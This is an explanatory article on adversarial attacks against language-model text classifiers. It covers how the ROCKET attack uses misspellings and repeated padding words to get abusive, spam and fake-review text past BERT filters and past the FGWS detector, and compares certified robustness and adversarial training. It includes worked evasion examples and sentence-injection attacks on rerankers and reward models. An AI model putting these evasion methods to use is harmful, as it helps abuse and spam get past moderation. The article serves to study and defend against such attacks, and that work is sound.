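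Suppose a filter blocks the sentence "Only a foolish clown would buy this ugly toaster". After adding the padding, ROCKET might pick "foolish", "clown", "ugly" and "toaster" and try "Only a foolih clo wn would buy this ulgy toas^ter peace peace peace…". If the filter blocks that too, it might next try "Only a fool ish c1own would buy this ug^ly toatser peace peace peace…". ROCKET stops as soon as one version passes. It never works out which word triggered the filter, whereas TextFooler uses many of its queries to rank the words.

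The attack needs some preparation. Chen and colleagues chose the padding and search limits based on how well the attack worked and whether the text kept its meaning. Their query counts exclude this trial and error, covering only the attack on each text.

### Where ROCKET won and lost

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called Advbench from ten existing datasets, two for each of the five tasks. They trained BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, on each dataset. Its accuracy on unaltered text ranged from 92.1% to 99.7%. They then compared ROCKET with five published attacks. Four of these, TextFooler, PWWS, SememePSO and BERT-Attack, substitute words, while DeepWordBug edits characters. BERT-Attack uses BERT to find substitutes that would fit in the sentence.

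The table compares ROCKET with whichever published attack had the highest success rate on each dataset. The query figures are averages per text.

| Dataset | Average words | ROCKET's success | ROCKET's queries | Best published attack | Its queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN (unreliable news) | 499 | 7.2% | 300 | BERT-Attack, 7.0% | 3,967 |
| SATNews (satirical news) | 647 | 4.4% | 324 | BERT-Attack, 30.6% | 5,102 |
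| Amazon-LB (unverified reviews) | 100 | 38.7% | 219 | BERT-Attack, 43.0% | 1,625 |
| CGFake (computer-written reviews) | 67 | 97.2% | 37 | BERT-Attack, 94.6% | 400 |
| HSOL (abusive tweets) | 14 | 72.4% | 19 | DeepWordBug, 85.4% | 22 |
| Jigsaw2018 (abusive Wikipedia comments) | 58 | 64.2% | 79 | DeepWordBug, 57.6% | 46 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 309 | 1.1% | 60 | BERT-Attack, 2.2% | 4,336 |
| Enron (spam) | 312 | 6.5% | 57 | BERT-Attack, 1.4% | 2,955 |
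| EDENCE (sensitive emails) | 22 | 84.5% | 21 | BERT-Attack, 90.3% | 141 |
| FAS (sensitive emails) | 29 | 82.0% | 53 | BERT-Attack, 92.4% | 306 |

ROCKET had the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets, and its lead on one of those, LUN, was negligible. Its advantage over BERT-Attack was that it needed only about a sixth to a seventieth as many queries. DeepWordBug's query counts were much closer to ROCKET's, and were lower on four datasets.

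The attack did badly on spam and news, where the texts are long. This may be partly because it stopped early. Chen and colleagues limited ROCKET to 30 modifications and two rounds on spam, and to 100 modifications and three rounds on news. Multiplying modifications by rounds gives 60 and 300, close to the average number of queries ROCKET used, so it probably reached its limit on most texts. But more attempts might not have helped much with spam, since BERT-Attack made thousands of queries per message and hardly ever succeeded.

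The padding may also have had no effect on news articles. Chen and colleagues cut all texts to 480 words, and BERT-base can read at most 512 tokens. Because BERT splits many words into several tokens, a 480-word article is likely to fill that space by itself, leaving no room for the 30 copies of "reuters" at the end. Most of the spam is short enough to leave room, but its padding may have been poorly chosen. Lowd and Meek found that good word attacks depend heavily on picking the right words, and the spam was padded with a row of ">" symbols instead of well-chosen words.

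Chen and colleagues say these tasks are hard for all the attacks because the attacks get no confidence scores and because BERT classifies the unaltered texts accurately. The lack of scores also makes the comparison less fair than it looks, since all five published attacks normally use scores and Chen and colleagues ran them without. TextFooler can barely rank the words without scores, because deleting a single word seldom changes the decision, and it succeeded on only 10.4% of the HSOL tweets. ROCKET never used scores, so it loses nothing. A stronger comparison would have included an attack designed to work from the classifier's decisions alone, such as the one by Maheshwary and colleagues.

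The labels on one dataset are also questionable. Amazon-LB uses Amazon's verification mark to decide which reviews are genuine, but honest reviewers don't always have the mark. Getting an unverified review past this classifier therefore doesn't show that a fake one would get past a shop.

### Did the abuse survive?

The case for ROCKET is stronger on validity. For each attack, Chen and colleagues took 100 pairs of original and altered texts from the review datasets and 100 from the abuse datasets. Three people rated how much of its harmful meaning each altered text kept, from 0 (none) to 2 (all), and the researchers combined the ratings by vote.

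| Attack | Fake reviews | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| PWWS | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| SememePSO | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 0.35 |

BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five datasets, but many of those successes were probably useless to an attacker, because its altered texts lost most of their harmful meaning on both tasks with human scores. DeepWordBug is a more serious rival because it got more abusive tweets past the classifier than ROCKET did, though its stronger setting often left the abuse unclear.

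ROCKET barely changed the abusive text, so it stayed readable. On HSOL, the altered tweets differed from the originals by an average of 1,083 character edits. The padding accounts for almost all of them, since 180 copies of "peace", each with a space, come to 1,080 characters. That leaves about three edits for the misspellings. ROCKET's results on tweets are therefore mainly evidence about padding. Chen and colleagues did not test the padding and the typos separately, so their results don't show how many tweets would have passed with either one alone.

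### How FGWS detects a swapped word

The detector they tested comes from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020). It relies on the fact that word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In PWWS attacks on long film reviews, the replaced words had an average log frequency of 6.9 in the training data, and their substitutes had 4.4. This corresponds to roughly 990 occurrences for a typical original word and 80 for a typical substitute.

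FGWS reverses the habit. It replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier becomes less confident in its answer. Let φ(x) be the logarithm of how often the word *x* occurs in the classifier's training data. For a text *X*, FGWS first collects the rare words, meaning those below a frequency threshold δ:

X<sub>E</sub> = { x ∈ X : φ(x) < δ }

For each rare word, it assembles a set of possible replacements *S(x)*. These are the word's synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups words by meaning, and its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings called GloVe. It picks the most frequent one:

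x′ = argmax<sub>w ∈ S(x)</sub> φ(w)

If x′ is more frequent than *x*, FGWS makes the replacement. Doing this for every rare word gives a new text *X′*. Finally, FGWS compares the classifier's confidence in its original answer *y* before and after, and flags the text if the drop exceeds a second threshold γ:

f(X)<sub>y</sub> − f(X′)<sub>y</sub> > γ

Mozes and colleagues give the example of a review line, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier then labelled the line negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, and the classifier labelled the line positive with 99.9% confidence. Its confidence in "negative" had fallen from 56.3% to about 0.1%, far more than any sensible threshold, so FGWS flagged the text.

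Ordinary texts also contain rare words, so FGWS inevitably raises some false alarms. In one harmless review, it changed "a tony hawk skating video" to "a kevin pitch skating video" and made several similar changes, which flipped the label. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of the unaltered texts they used for tuning.

They tested it on RoBERTa classifiers with four word-substitution attacks. The table gives its F1 scores:

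| Attack | Long film reviews (IMDb) | One-sentence film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 86.6% | 71.0% |
| Most damaging synonyms ("Prioritized") | 91.4% | 80.3% |
| GeneticAttack | 85.4% | 67.7% |
| PWWS | 82.3% | 74.2% |

The best score, 91.4%, comes from the same kind of attack that Mozes and colleagues had used to choose δ. The scores for GeneticAttack and PWWS better indicate how well FGWS detects attacks it was not tuned on. Still, FGWS matched or beat DISP, a much more complex earlier detector built from two BERT models, in seven of the eight comparisons.

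### Why typos and padding slip through

Mozes and colleagues did not test padding or typos, so the explanation that follows is an inference from how the algorithm works.

A misspelling such as "fooilsh" is extremely rare, so FGWS selects it for replacement. But WordNet has no entry for "fooilsh", and a set of word embeddings is unlikely to include it. If this leaves *S(x)* empty, FGWS keeps the word as it is. When that happens to every rare word in the text, *X′* is identical to *X*, so the drop in confidence is zero and FGWS lets the text through.

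Splitting a word can also hide it by producing a common word. "Fool ish" contains "fool", which may be common enough that FGWS leaves it unchanged.

Some misspellings do have listed neighbours. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, FGWS corrected "cheesey" to "cheesy", presumably because the misspelling is common enough to have its own embedding. An attacker's random edits will rarely produce such a common misspelling.

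Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) later had the same problem when they compared several detectors in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*. They gave no results for FGWS on two character-level attacks because the method could not find synonyms for some of the altered words.

Padding gets through for the opposite reason. The attacker adds words like "peace" because they are common in harmless messages. If their frequency is above δ, FGWS doesn't replace them, and they pull the classifier towards "harmless" just as strongly in *X′* as in *X*. FGWS might replace a rare word elsewhere in the text, but the padding would still outweigh the change. For example, the classifier's confidence in "harmless" might fall from 95% to 93%, which is too small a drop to trigger the detector when γ is 0.05.

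### What FGWS caught

Chen and colleagues gave FGWS only texts that had already fooled the classifier. They left out news and spam, where the attacks had produced few successes. The table shows the percentage of each attack's texts that FGWS flagged:

| Attack | Amazon-LB | CGFake | HSOL | Jigsaw2018 | EDENCE | FAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 70 | 7 | 90 | 71 | 59 | 71 |
| TextFooler | 74 | 8 | 86 | 33 | 53 | 64 |
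| SememePSO | 80 | 14 | 83 | 61 | 67 | 75 |
| BERT-Attack | 44 | 6 | 34 | 22 | 34 | 38 |
| ROCKET | 35 | 2 | 30 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 10 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 12 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

DeepWordBug's results fit the explanation well. The stronger setting made about twice as many character edits to the tweets as the weaker one, and FGWS caught 1.4% of the resulting texts, compared with 12.5% at the weaker setting. More typos leave fewer words that FGWS can look up. If Chen and colleagues followed the original procedure and allowed false alarms on up to 10% of ordinary texts, FGWS may even have flagged the heavily misspelled tweets less often than normal ones.

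ROCKET's 30% is harder to explain. If FGWS ignores both typos and padding, it should have caught almost none of ROCKET's tweets. ROCKET may have left most of the original words intact, including rare slang that FGWS could replace with something the classifier recognised as abusive. Or "peace" may have been rare enough in this fairly small collection of tweets to fall below δ, in which case FGWS would have replaced all 180 copies. Chen and colleagues do not report which words FGWS changed.

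FGWS also did poorly against BERT-Attack, even though BERT-Attack substitutes whole words. A likely reason is that BERT suggests words that fit the sentence, and these are often common. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, a 2022 comparison of detectors, is consistent with this. It found that FGWS did worse against BAE, another attack that takes its substitutes from BERT, and put this down to FGWS's reliance on rare words. FGWS is good at catching attacks that use rare synonyms, but its weaknesses aren't limited to simple attacks, since BERT-Attack needs far more computation than ROCKET.

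### How many texts get past both?

An attacker has to get past the classifier and the detector. If an attack fools the classifier with probability *s*, and the detector flags a share *d* of those successes, the share that passes both is

s × (1 − d)

For TextFooler on the HSOL tweets, this is 0.104 × (1 − 0.86), or about 1.5%. The same calculation for all the attacks gives:

| Attack | Fools the classifier | FGWS flags | Passes both |
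|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 9.9% | 89.8% | 1.0% |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 86.0% | 1.5% |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 83.2% | 11% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 33.5% | 38% |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 56.4% | 12.5% | 49% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 30.0% | 51% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 1.4% | 84% |

Chen and colleagues did not do this calculation. It assumes that the texts they gave to FGWS were typical of those that had fooled the classifier in the main experiment. That seems reasonable, since both experiments used the same datasets and attacks, but the researchers do not say how they chose the texts for the second one.

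TextFooler did worse than ROCKET partly because it had to work without confidence scores, but restoring them would not close the gap. Even if TextFooler had fooled the classifier every time, at an 86% detection rate only 14% of its texts would have got through, compared with 51% of ROCKET's.

These figures also apply only if the site blocks every text FGWS flags. If the site instead uses FGWS to repair those texts and then reruns the classifier, ROCKET succeeds more often. FGWS restored the correct label for only 12.75% of ROCKET's tweets, so about 63% would still get through. For TextFooler, the figure would stay below 2%, because FGWS repaired nearly every tweet it flagged.

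The ranking of the top attacks changes when validity is considered. DeepWordBug's stronger setting gets 84% of the tweets past the defence, but its average validity score on abuse was 1.03 out of 2, so many of those tweets may no longer clearly insult anyone, while nearly all of ROCKET's still do.

None of the attacks took FGWS into account. An attacker facing both components would see only whether a text appeared on the site and could keep running ROCKET until one did, so ROCKET's true success rate against the pair could be higher than 51%. Synonym attacks could adapt too. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) reports that FGWS performed poorly when the attacker could also attack the detector, possibly because the attacker could stick to common words. But when Mozes and colleagues restricted their attacks to substitutes as common as the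 original words, the attacks succeeded much less often because they had fewer words to choose from.

### Was a leading defence defeated?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the state-of-the-art defence, FGWS, "cannot handle" their simple attack, ROCKET. Their results support this conclusion for that defence and attack, but they don't show that FGWS failed at what it was designed to do.

FGWS was a leading defence only against word substitution. Mozes and colleagues had said that it "solely focuses on word-level attacks" and that DISP was a more general detector because it had also learned to recognise character-level changes. They had deliberately left attacks like DeepWordBug out of their analysis because typos obviously turn common words into rare ones, and they wanted to find out whether synonym attacks did the same. Chen and colleagues tested neither DISP nor a spelling corrector.

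Still, their criticism is fair if it is about how people might use FGWS. A website that used it as a general attack detector would be badly exposed to typing tricks, and most website operators would care more about typos than about rare synonyms such as "odoriferous".

The experiment also used only one detector and one victim model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of using one victim model and attribute it to a lack of computing resources. They give no false-alarm rates for the detector, which makes its detection rate hard to judge, since a detector that flagged every text would score 100%.

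On CGFake, FGWS caught almost nothing from any attack, including the synonym attacks it was built for, so something other than typos or padding must be responsible. Perhaps the classifier recognises computer-written reviews by their smoothness, so that any clumsy change makes them look human. FGWS's own replacements would then add to the clumsiness and make the classifier more confident in its wrong answer instead of less. This guess would also explain why ROCKET needed so little effort to succeed 97% of the time on this dataset.

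Some of the samples look very small. On Amazon-LB, FGWS repaired 57.89% of TextFooler's texts and detected 73.68%, which fits 11 and 14 texts out of 19. The sample could also be a multiple of 19, but if it was 19, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. The HSOL figures are more reliable. The smallest samples that fit the percentages there are 100 texts for TextFooler and 353 for ROCKET, and at those sizes a gap between 86% and 30% is far too large to be chance.

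Another problem is that the padding makes the texts too long to post as normal tweets. The average HSOL tweet has 14 words, so after ROCKET has added 180 copies of "peace", about 93% of the text is padding. It would be more than 1,000 characters long, and Twitter's limit for ordinary users has been 280 since 2017. The attack is more realistic for a comment section that accepts long posts, but an operator there could defeat this version by deleting repeated words. A more careful attacker would vary the padding, which ROCKET does not do.

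The human validity score of 1.98 is not enough to show whether this is a good attack. The judges were asked whether the abusive meaning survived, and it plainly did, because the insult comes first and ROCKET hardly changed it. A reader would also see at once that the text was odd, but in Chen and colleagues' ranking of what attackers want, avoiding notice matters less than getting the insult across.

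They were also surprised that a language model scored ROCKET's tweets as more fluent than the originals. They suspect that language models are trained on so much informal writing that ROCKET's misspellings don't count as unusual. The padding offers a simpler explanation. A language model scores a text as fluent if each word is easy to predict, and after a few dozen copies of "peace", the next word is very easy to predict. The results across datasets fit this explanation. The model's perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict, fell by 96% to 98% on the two abuse datasets, which had 180 copies of the padding word. It rose on the review datasets, which had only 11.

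### Later tests

No one appears to have published a repeat of the ROCKET experiment against FGWS, but researchers have reused parts of it separately. For example, *Q-FAKER* (2025) tested a new attack on four of Advbench's five tasks, leaving out unreliable news.

FGWS has held up fairly well against the kind of attack it was built for. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) rebuilt it and tested it on equal numbers of normal texts and texts altered by PWWS. It correctly classified 82% to 92% of the texts in 13 of 14 combinations of dataset and classifier, and 63% in the other. Zhang and colleagues found that its F1 scores were 0.82 to 0.90 against PWWS and 0.68 to 0.87 against TextFooler. They suggest that it did better against PWWS because PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, where FGWS also looks for replacements.

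Rusert then tried to make the detectors raise false alarms. RedHerring adds words to a text so that the detector reports an attack while the classifier still gives the right answer. The aim is to waste moderators' time until they stop trusting the detector. FGWS's accuracy was on average 62 percentage points lower on the altered texts than on the unaltered versions. Few outsiders could run RedHerring as described, because it needs confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector, but it shows that FGWS can also fail by being too sensitive.

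Other detectors have done much better against typos. WDR removes each word in turn and records how the classifier's scores change, which works whether or not the word has synonyms. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on news articles and long film reviews, it achieved F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.95 against DeepWordBug and TextBugger. Their own detector, MLMD, scored higher in every test. It hides each word in turn, uses a language model to fill the gap, and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. Replacing a misspelled word with a real one often restores the answer the classifier gave before the attack.

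Zhang and colleagues did not test padding. Both methods might miss it because they examine one word at a time, and removing one "peace" from ROCKET's tweets leaves the other 179.

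## Why can a defence stop an elaborate attack and miss a simple one?

FGWS does well against rare synonyms and badly against typos and padding because it is designed for one kind of change. Other defences, including some with a mathematical proof, have the same limitation. An elaborate attack may search thoroughly through changes that the defence covers, while a simple attack makes a change that it doesn't.

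### What a robustness score covers

The robust accuracy of a classifier for a perturbation set *A*, written R<sub>A</sub>, is the share of texts that it labels correctly under every change in *A*. Pruthi and colleagues applied this worst-case measure to typos.

If *A* contains every change in *B*, a text that survives *A* also survives *B*, so R<sub>B</sub> is at least as high as R<sub>A</sub>. But R<sub>B</sub> can be lower if *B* includes changes that *A* lacks. Suppose that, for each text, *B* includes one altered version that is not in *A*. A classifier could be right about everything in *A* and wrong about all the extra versions, which would make its robust accuracy 100% on *A* and 0% on *B*.

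The sets that researchers use for text overlap only partly. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes two main kinds of attack, on tokens and on characters, and notes that both keep the edit distance small. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements it takes to turn one text into another, and it depends on the unit. Here are four changes to a sentence containing "foolish", counted both ways:

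| Change | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| foolish → silly | 6 | 1 |
| foolish → foolih | 1 | 1 |
| foolish → fool ish | 1 | 2 |
| Add nine copies of "peace" | 54 | 9 |

A limit of two character edits allows "foolih" and "fool ish" but not "silly". A limit of one word edit allows "silly" and "foolih" but not "fool ish". Neither limit allows the padding. A limit of one word edit would also let an attacker replace "foolish" with "brilliant", so designers usually require the new word to be a synonym, which excludes "foolih".

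Attacks therefore can't be put in a single order from weakest to strongest. If two attacks search the same set of changes, the more thorough one should find more errors. Otherwise, the more successful attack depends on which changes the classifier handles badly, and a defence can reverse the result. On abusive tweets, for example, SememePSO fooled Chen and colleagues' classifier more often than BERT-Attack did, but far fewer of SememePSO's texts than BERT-Attack's would also have got past the FGWS defence.

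### A filter small enough to check by hand

A filter could give each word a weight, add up the weights and block any text that scores above zero. For example, it could start from −1, add 3 for an insulting word and subtract 0.25 for each "peace". All other words, including those it has never seen, would have a weight of zero.

score = −1 + 3 × (insulting words) − 0.25 × (copies of "peace")

"What a foolish plan" scores 2, so the filter blocks it. To defend against word substitution, the designer also gives every synonym of "foolish" a weight of 3.

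| Text | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What a foolish plan | −1 + 3 = 2 | Blocked |
| What a silly plan | −1 + 3 = 2 | Blocked |
| What a fooilsh plan | −1 + 0 = −1 | Passes |
| What a foolish plan, plus nine copies of "peace" | −1 + 3 − 2.25 = −0.25 | Passes |

An attacker who knows every weight and tries every synonym will still fail, because each version scores 2. The filter's robust accuracy against synonyms is therefore perfect, and a better search can't lower it. But someone who knows nothing about the filter can get through with one typo. Padding takes a little more luck, because the attacker has to guess a word with a negative weight. Eight copies of "peace" would be enough, because they bring the score to zero and the filter blocks only scores above zero.

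Fixing one weakness leaves the other in place. If the designer changes the weight of "peace" to zero, the padding stops working but "fooilsh" still passes. If the designer instead gives unknown words a weight of 3, the filter blocks "fooilsh", but nine copies of "peace" still get the insult through. The filter also blocks a harmless message that contains an unfamiliar surname.

This arithmetic applies directly to naive Bayes filters, which also add up evidence word by word. It applies less well to neural classifiers, where a word's effect depends on the words around it and a misspelled word may still contain pieces the classifier can use.

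*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of classifier on spam text messages. The researchers tested six visible attacks, which mostly changed one character in common spam words, on 300 spam messages. Three classifiers that use only which words a message contains caught 62% to 77% of the spam before the attacks and 9% to 18% afterwards, close to what the toy predicts. BERT caught 99.0% before and at least 94.1% after each attack, probably because a spam message contains plenty of other clues. But when the researchers replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, BERT caught only 41.3%.

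Repetition also works differently in a neural model. In the toy model, each extra "peace" lowers the score by the same amount. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested inserted sentences designed to steer a neural decision model towards a particular answer. Repetition made the attack slightly weaker, with one copy of a sentence succeeding on 51% of texts and eight copies on 44%. Nobody could calculate from a list of weights how many copies of "peace" would get a given insult past BERT.

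The point about perturbation sets applies to any classifier, not only those that add up weights, because a test on one set doesn't check the classifier's answers outside that set.

### What a proof guarantees

Giving synonyms identical weights works in a toy example but not with a real vocabulary, because chains of near-synonyms eventually link "good" to "bad". Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found that merging these chains would put 19,122 words from a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They instead kept the words distinct and trained a classifier so that they could prove its answer would stay the same when words were replaced with synonyms.

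Their perturbation set is precise. For each word *x<sub>i</sub>* in a text of *L* words, they define a set *S(x, i)* containing the word itself and up to eight similar words that a language model finds plausible in that sentence. An altered text may use any combination:

B(x) = { x̃<sub>1</sub>, …, x̃<sub>L</sub> : x̃<sub>i</sub> ∈ S(x, i) for every i }

Every word can change at once, so the median film review in their data has 10<sup>31</sup> versions. No search could try them all.

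The proof uses interval bound propagation, which works with ranges of numbers instead of individual texts. If the toy filter's synonyms had weights between 2.6 and 3.2 instead of exactly 3, the score of "What a foolish plan" would be between 1.6 and 2.2, whichever synonym the attacker chose. Even the lowest score is above zero, so we know without testing any version that the filter would block them all.

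For a neural network, the method starts with the embeddings. At each position in the text, it finds the lowest and highest value of each number in the embeddings of the allowed words. It then uses these ranges to calculate a range for each layer's outputs, ending with the final score. If every score in that range gives the correct label, the text is certified. The ranges are wider than necessary because they include combinations of numbers that match no real word, so a text can fail certification even when no attack on it would succeed.

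Ordinary classifiers produce ranges too wide to be useful, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to narrow them. The training minimises a mixture of the usual loss *f* and the highest loss *u* that the ranges allow, with κ setting the balance:

(1 − κ) f + κ u

They compared this with ordinary training and with adding randomly substituted texts to the training data. The table gives results for one type of neural network on 1,000 film reviews:

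| Training | Correct under a synonym attack | Proved correct on the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. The first can be too high because an attack may miss errors, and the second can be too low because the proof may fail to certify safe texts. With certified training, the two are less than a point apart. A better search could lower the 75.0% slightly, but no search of this set can lower it below 74.2% on these reviews. Certified training also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

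The guarantee covers only the texts in *B(x)*, which all have exactly *L* words because each original word is replaced by exactly one word. Splitting "foolish" into "fool ish" produces a text of *L* + 1 words, and padding also adds words, so the proof covers neither. A misspelling leaves the number of words unchanged, but the proof covers it only if it is on the list of allowed replacements. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work. They thought their method could handle typos in principle, although a word has more possible typos than synonyms.

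The set also leaves out some word substitutions. Jia and colleagues adapted a synonym attack called GeneticAttack, whose original version could replace a word and then replace the replacement, drifting further from the original meaning each time. They allowed only one replacement per word and judged it against the original sentence. This makes the set easier to define and probably keeps more of the altered texts valid, but an attacker using the original program could make substitutions outside the set.

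Later proofs cover more texts, but not necessarily more kinds of change. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports certified accuracy of 76.45% on the same collection of film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, again for word substitutions. In its tests, interval bound propagation gave no usable result on BERT, because the ranges widen at each layer until they are too loose. Other kinds of change need another proof. For example, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies interval bound propagation to substituted symbols.

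### Training against one attack and facing another

Adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, so its protection has no sharply defined limit. A classifier trained on one attack might learn something that helps against others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin measured how often this happens.

Their models score texts rather than sort them into classes. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query, a reranker improves the order of those passages, and a reward model rates a chatbot's responses. These models make an error when they give the wrong text the higher score. The results are therefore indirect evidence about spam or abuse filters, although the training methods and many of the attacks are similar.

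The researchers used five attacks:

- **Rudimentary edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **HotFlip** replaces tokens, guided by the model's gradients.
- **Language-model swaps** replace words with others that a language model considers plausible.
- **Sentence injection** adds an unrelated sentence to a good text.
- **Query injection** adds the user's query to an irrelevant passage.

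The first three are searches that build up changes over as many as 512 steps, testing up to 256 versions at each step. They succeed against retrievers and rerankers if an irrelevant passage reaches first place, and against reward models if a rejected response outscores the preferred one. Sentence injection involves no search and succeeds whenever adding a randomly chosen sentence raises the score of a relevant passage or preferred response, which it should not do. A 20% success rate for sentence injection is therefore not directly comparable with 20% for HotFlip.

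For most of the training methods, the researchers attacked the training texts with a single edit or injection and penalised the model if the altered text scored higher than the original. They also tried shifting the embeddings slightly instead of changing any words, a method called PGD (projected gradient descent). The table gives the attack success rates for the reranker, at medium training strength:

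| Trained against | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Rudimentary edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Injection | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
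| All four | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training a model against HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, cut HotFlip's success rate from 97.9% to 88.3%. It did not help against sentence injection, which adds an irrelevant sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the model then scores the passage higher. Sentence injection succeeded 21.8% of the time after HotFlip training, compared with 21.1% without it. Training against sentence injection cut that rate to 0.2%.

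Injection training did not protect against HotFlip either. After that training, HotFlip succeeded every time and needed an average of 52 steps, down from 62. But HotFlip training did reduce the success rate of rudimentary edits from 94.2% to 85.2%, possibly because both attacks damage individual words.

A defence can also change which attack is quickest. Against the untrained reranker, HotFlip was the quickest, taking an average of 62 steps compared with 88 for language-model swaps. After HotFlip training, it took 178 steps and language-model swaps took 111, so an attacker without access to the model's gradients now had the quicker attack. These averages count each failure as 512 steps.

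Injection training transferred poorly to other attacks, except in reward models. There, it reduced the success of rudimentary edits from 93.3% to 85.0% and of HotFlip from 95.3% to 92.0%, and increased the average number of attack steps by about half or more. Tamber and colleagues do not explain why reward models differ, so it would be risky to expect the same from a text classifier.

Combined training gave the broadest protection. It worked especially well on reward models, where it cut HotFlip's success rate to 64.7%, compared with 68.3% for training against HotFlip alone. On the reranker, training against a single attack still gave better protection against that attack, as the table shows. Combined training had little effect on the models' ordinary performance, which rose slightly for retrievers and rerankers and fell slightly for reward models. By contrast, certified training lowered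 the performance of Jia and colleagues' film-review classifier by eight percentage points.

Most of the success rates for the three searches remain very high, partly because the attacks had such large budgets. Tamber and colleagues tested this by attacking a retriever with rudimentary edits under a small search and a large one, before and after strong training against those edits:

| Search | Success before training | Success after training |
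|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 versions per step | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 versions per step | 99.66% | 78.01% |

The trained retriever looks nearly secure against the small search, but the attack succeeds more than three-quarters of the time with the large one. The training still made the attack harder, raising the average number of steps from 63 to 263. Its value depends on whether an attacker can do the extra work.

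The larger budget allows more edits as well as a longer search, so it also expands the perturbation set. An edited passage can rank first in search results even if half of it is gibberish, but an insult has to stay readable, and hundreds of typos would ruin a short comment. The 78% is a reason to be wary of small test budgets, but it is not an estimate of how often typos would get past an abuse filter.

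### Transfer between attacks on text classifiers

Salman and colleagues ran a similar test on an actual classifier. They trained BERT on spam messages with inserted letters and on messages with inserted invisible characters, then tested it against seven attacks it had not seen. They compared it with ordinary BERT and with a version trained on all the attacks. The table gives the share of altered spam that each version caught, leaving out an attack that reverses the displayed text, which does not survive being sent as a text message:

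| Unseen attack | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted characters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped characters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Visible look-alikes, such as 0 for o | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

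Salman and colleagues conclude that protection is "class-bounded", meaning that it transfers well to similar changes but poorly to letters from other alphabets, where a gap of 19.8 percentage points remains. A filter that misses one in five altered messages still has a serious weakness. But ordinary BERT already handled the other five attacks well, so training could add only two to three points, or fewer than a dozen messages in a test set of 300. The largest gain by far, 38 points, was against letters from other alphabets, an attack BERT had not seen in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that protection transfers partly between different kinds of change than that it transfers almost completely within one kind.

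A defence can also transfer to an attack that uses the same method but changes a different part of the text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested classifiers trained to resist a gradient-guided attack that adds tokens to a text. On a spam task, even the smallest models also resisted versions that added the tokens in a different position, but on a much harder task, a model with 0.5 billion parameters did not. Success on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the same training will transfer on a hard one.

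Khan and P designed their experiment to separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of extra training. Their victim, Laya, reads a text and a list of possible answers and assigns each answer a probability, so it works as a classifier whose categories can change. They trained several copies on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones. For the control, the extras were repeats of existing examples. For the other copies, they were the same repeats with attacks added. The researchers then tested all the copies on attacks that none had seen. The first row gives the success rates against the control, and the others show the change in percentage points:

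| Extra training examples | Unseen steering sentences | Unseen character edits | Unseen padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (control) | 34.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Steering sentences | −30.0 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| Character edits | −4.5 | −3.7 | +6.2 |
| Padding | −15.8 | −1.8 | −7.7 |
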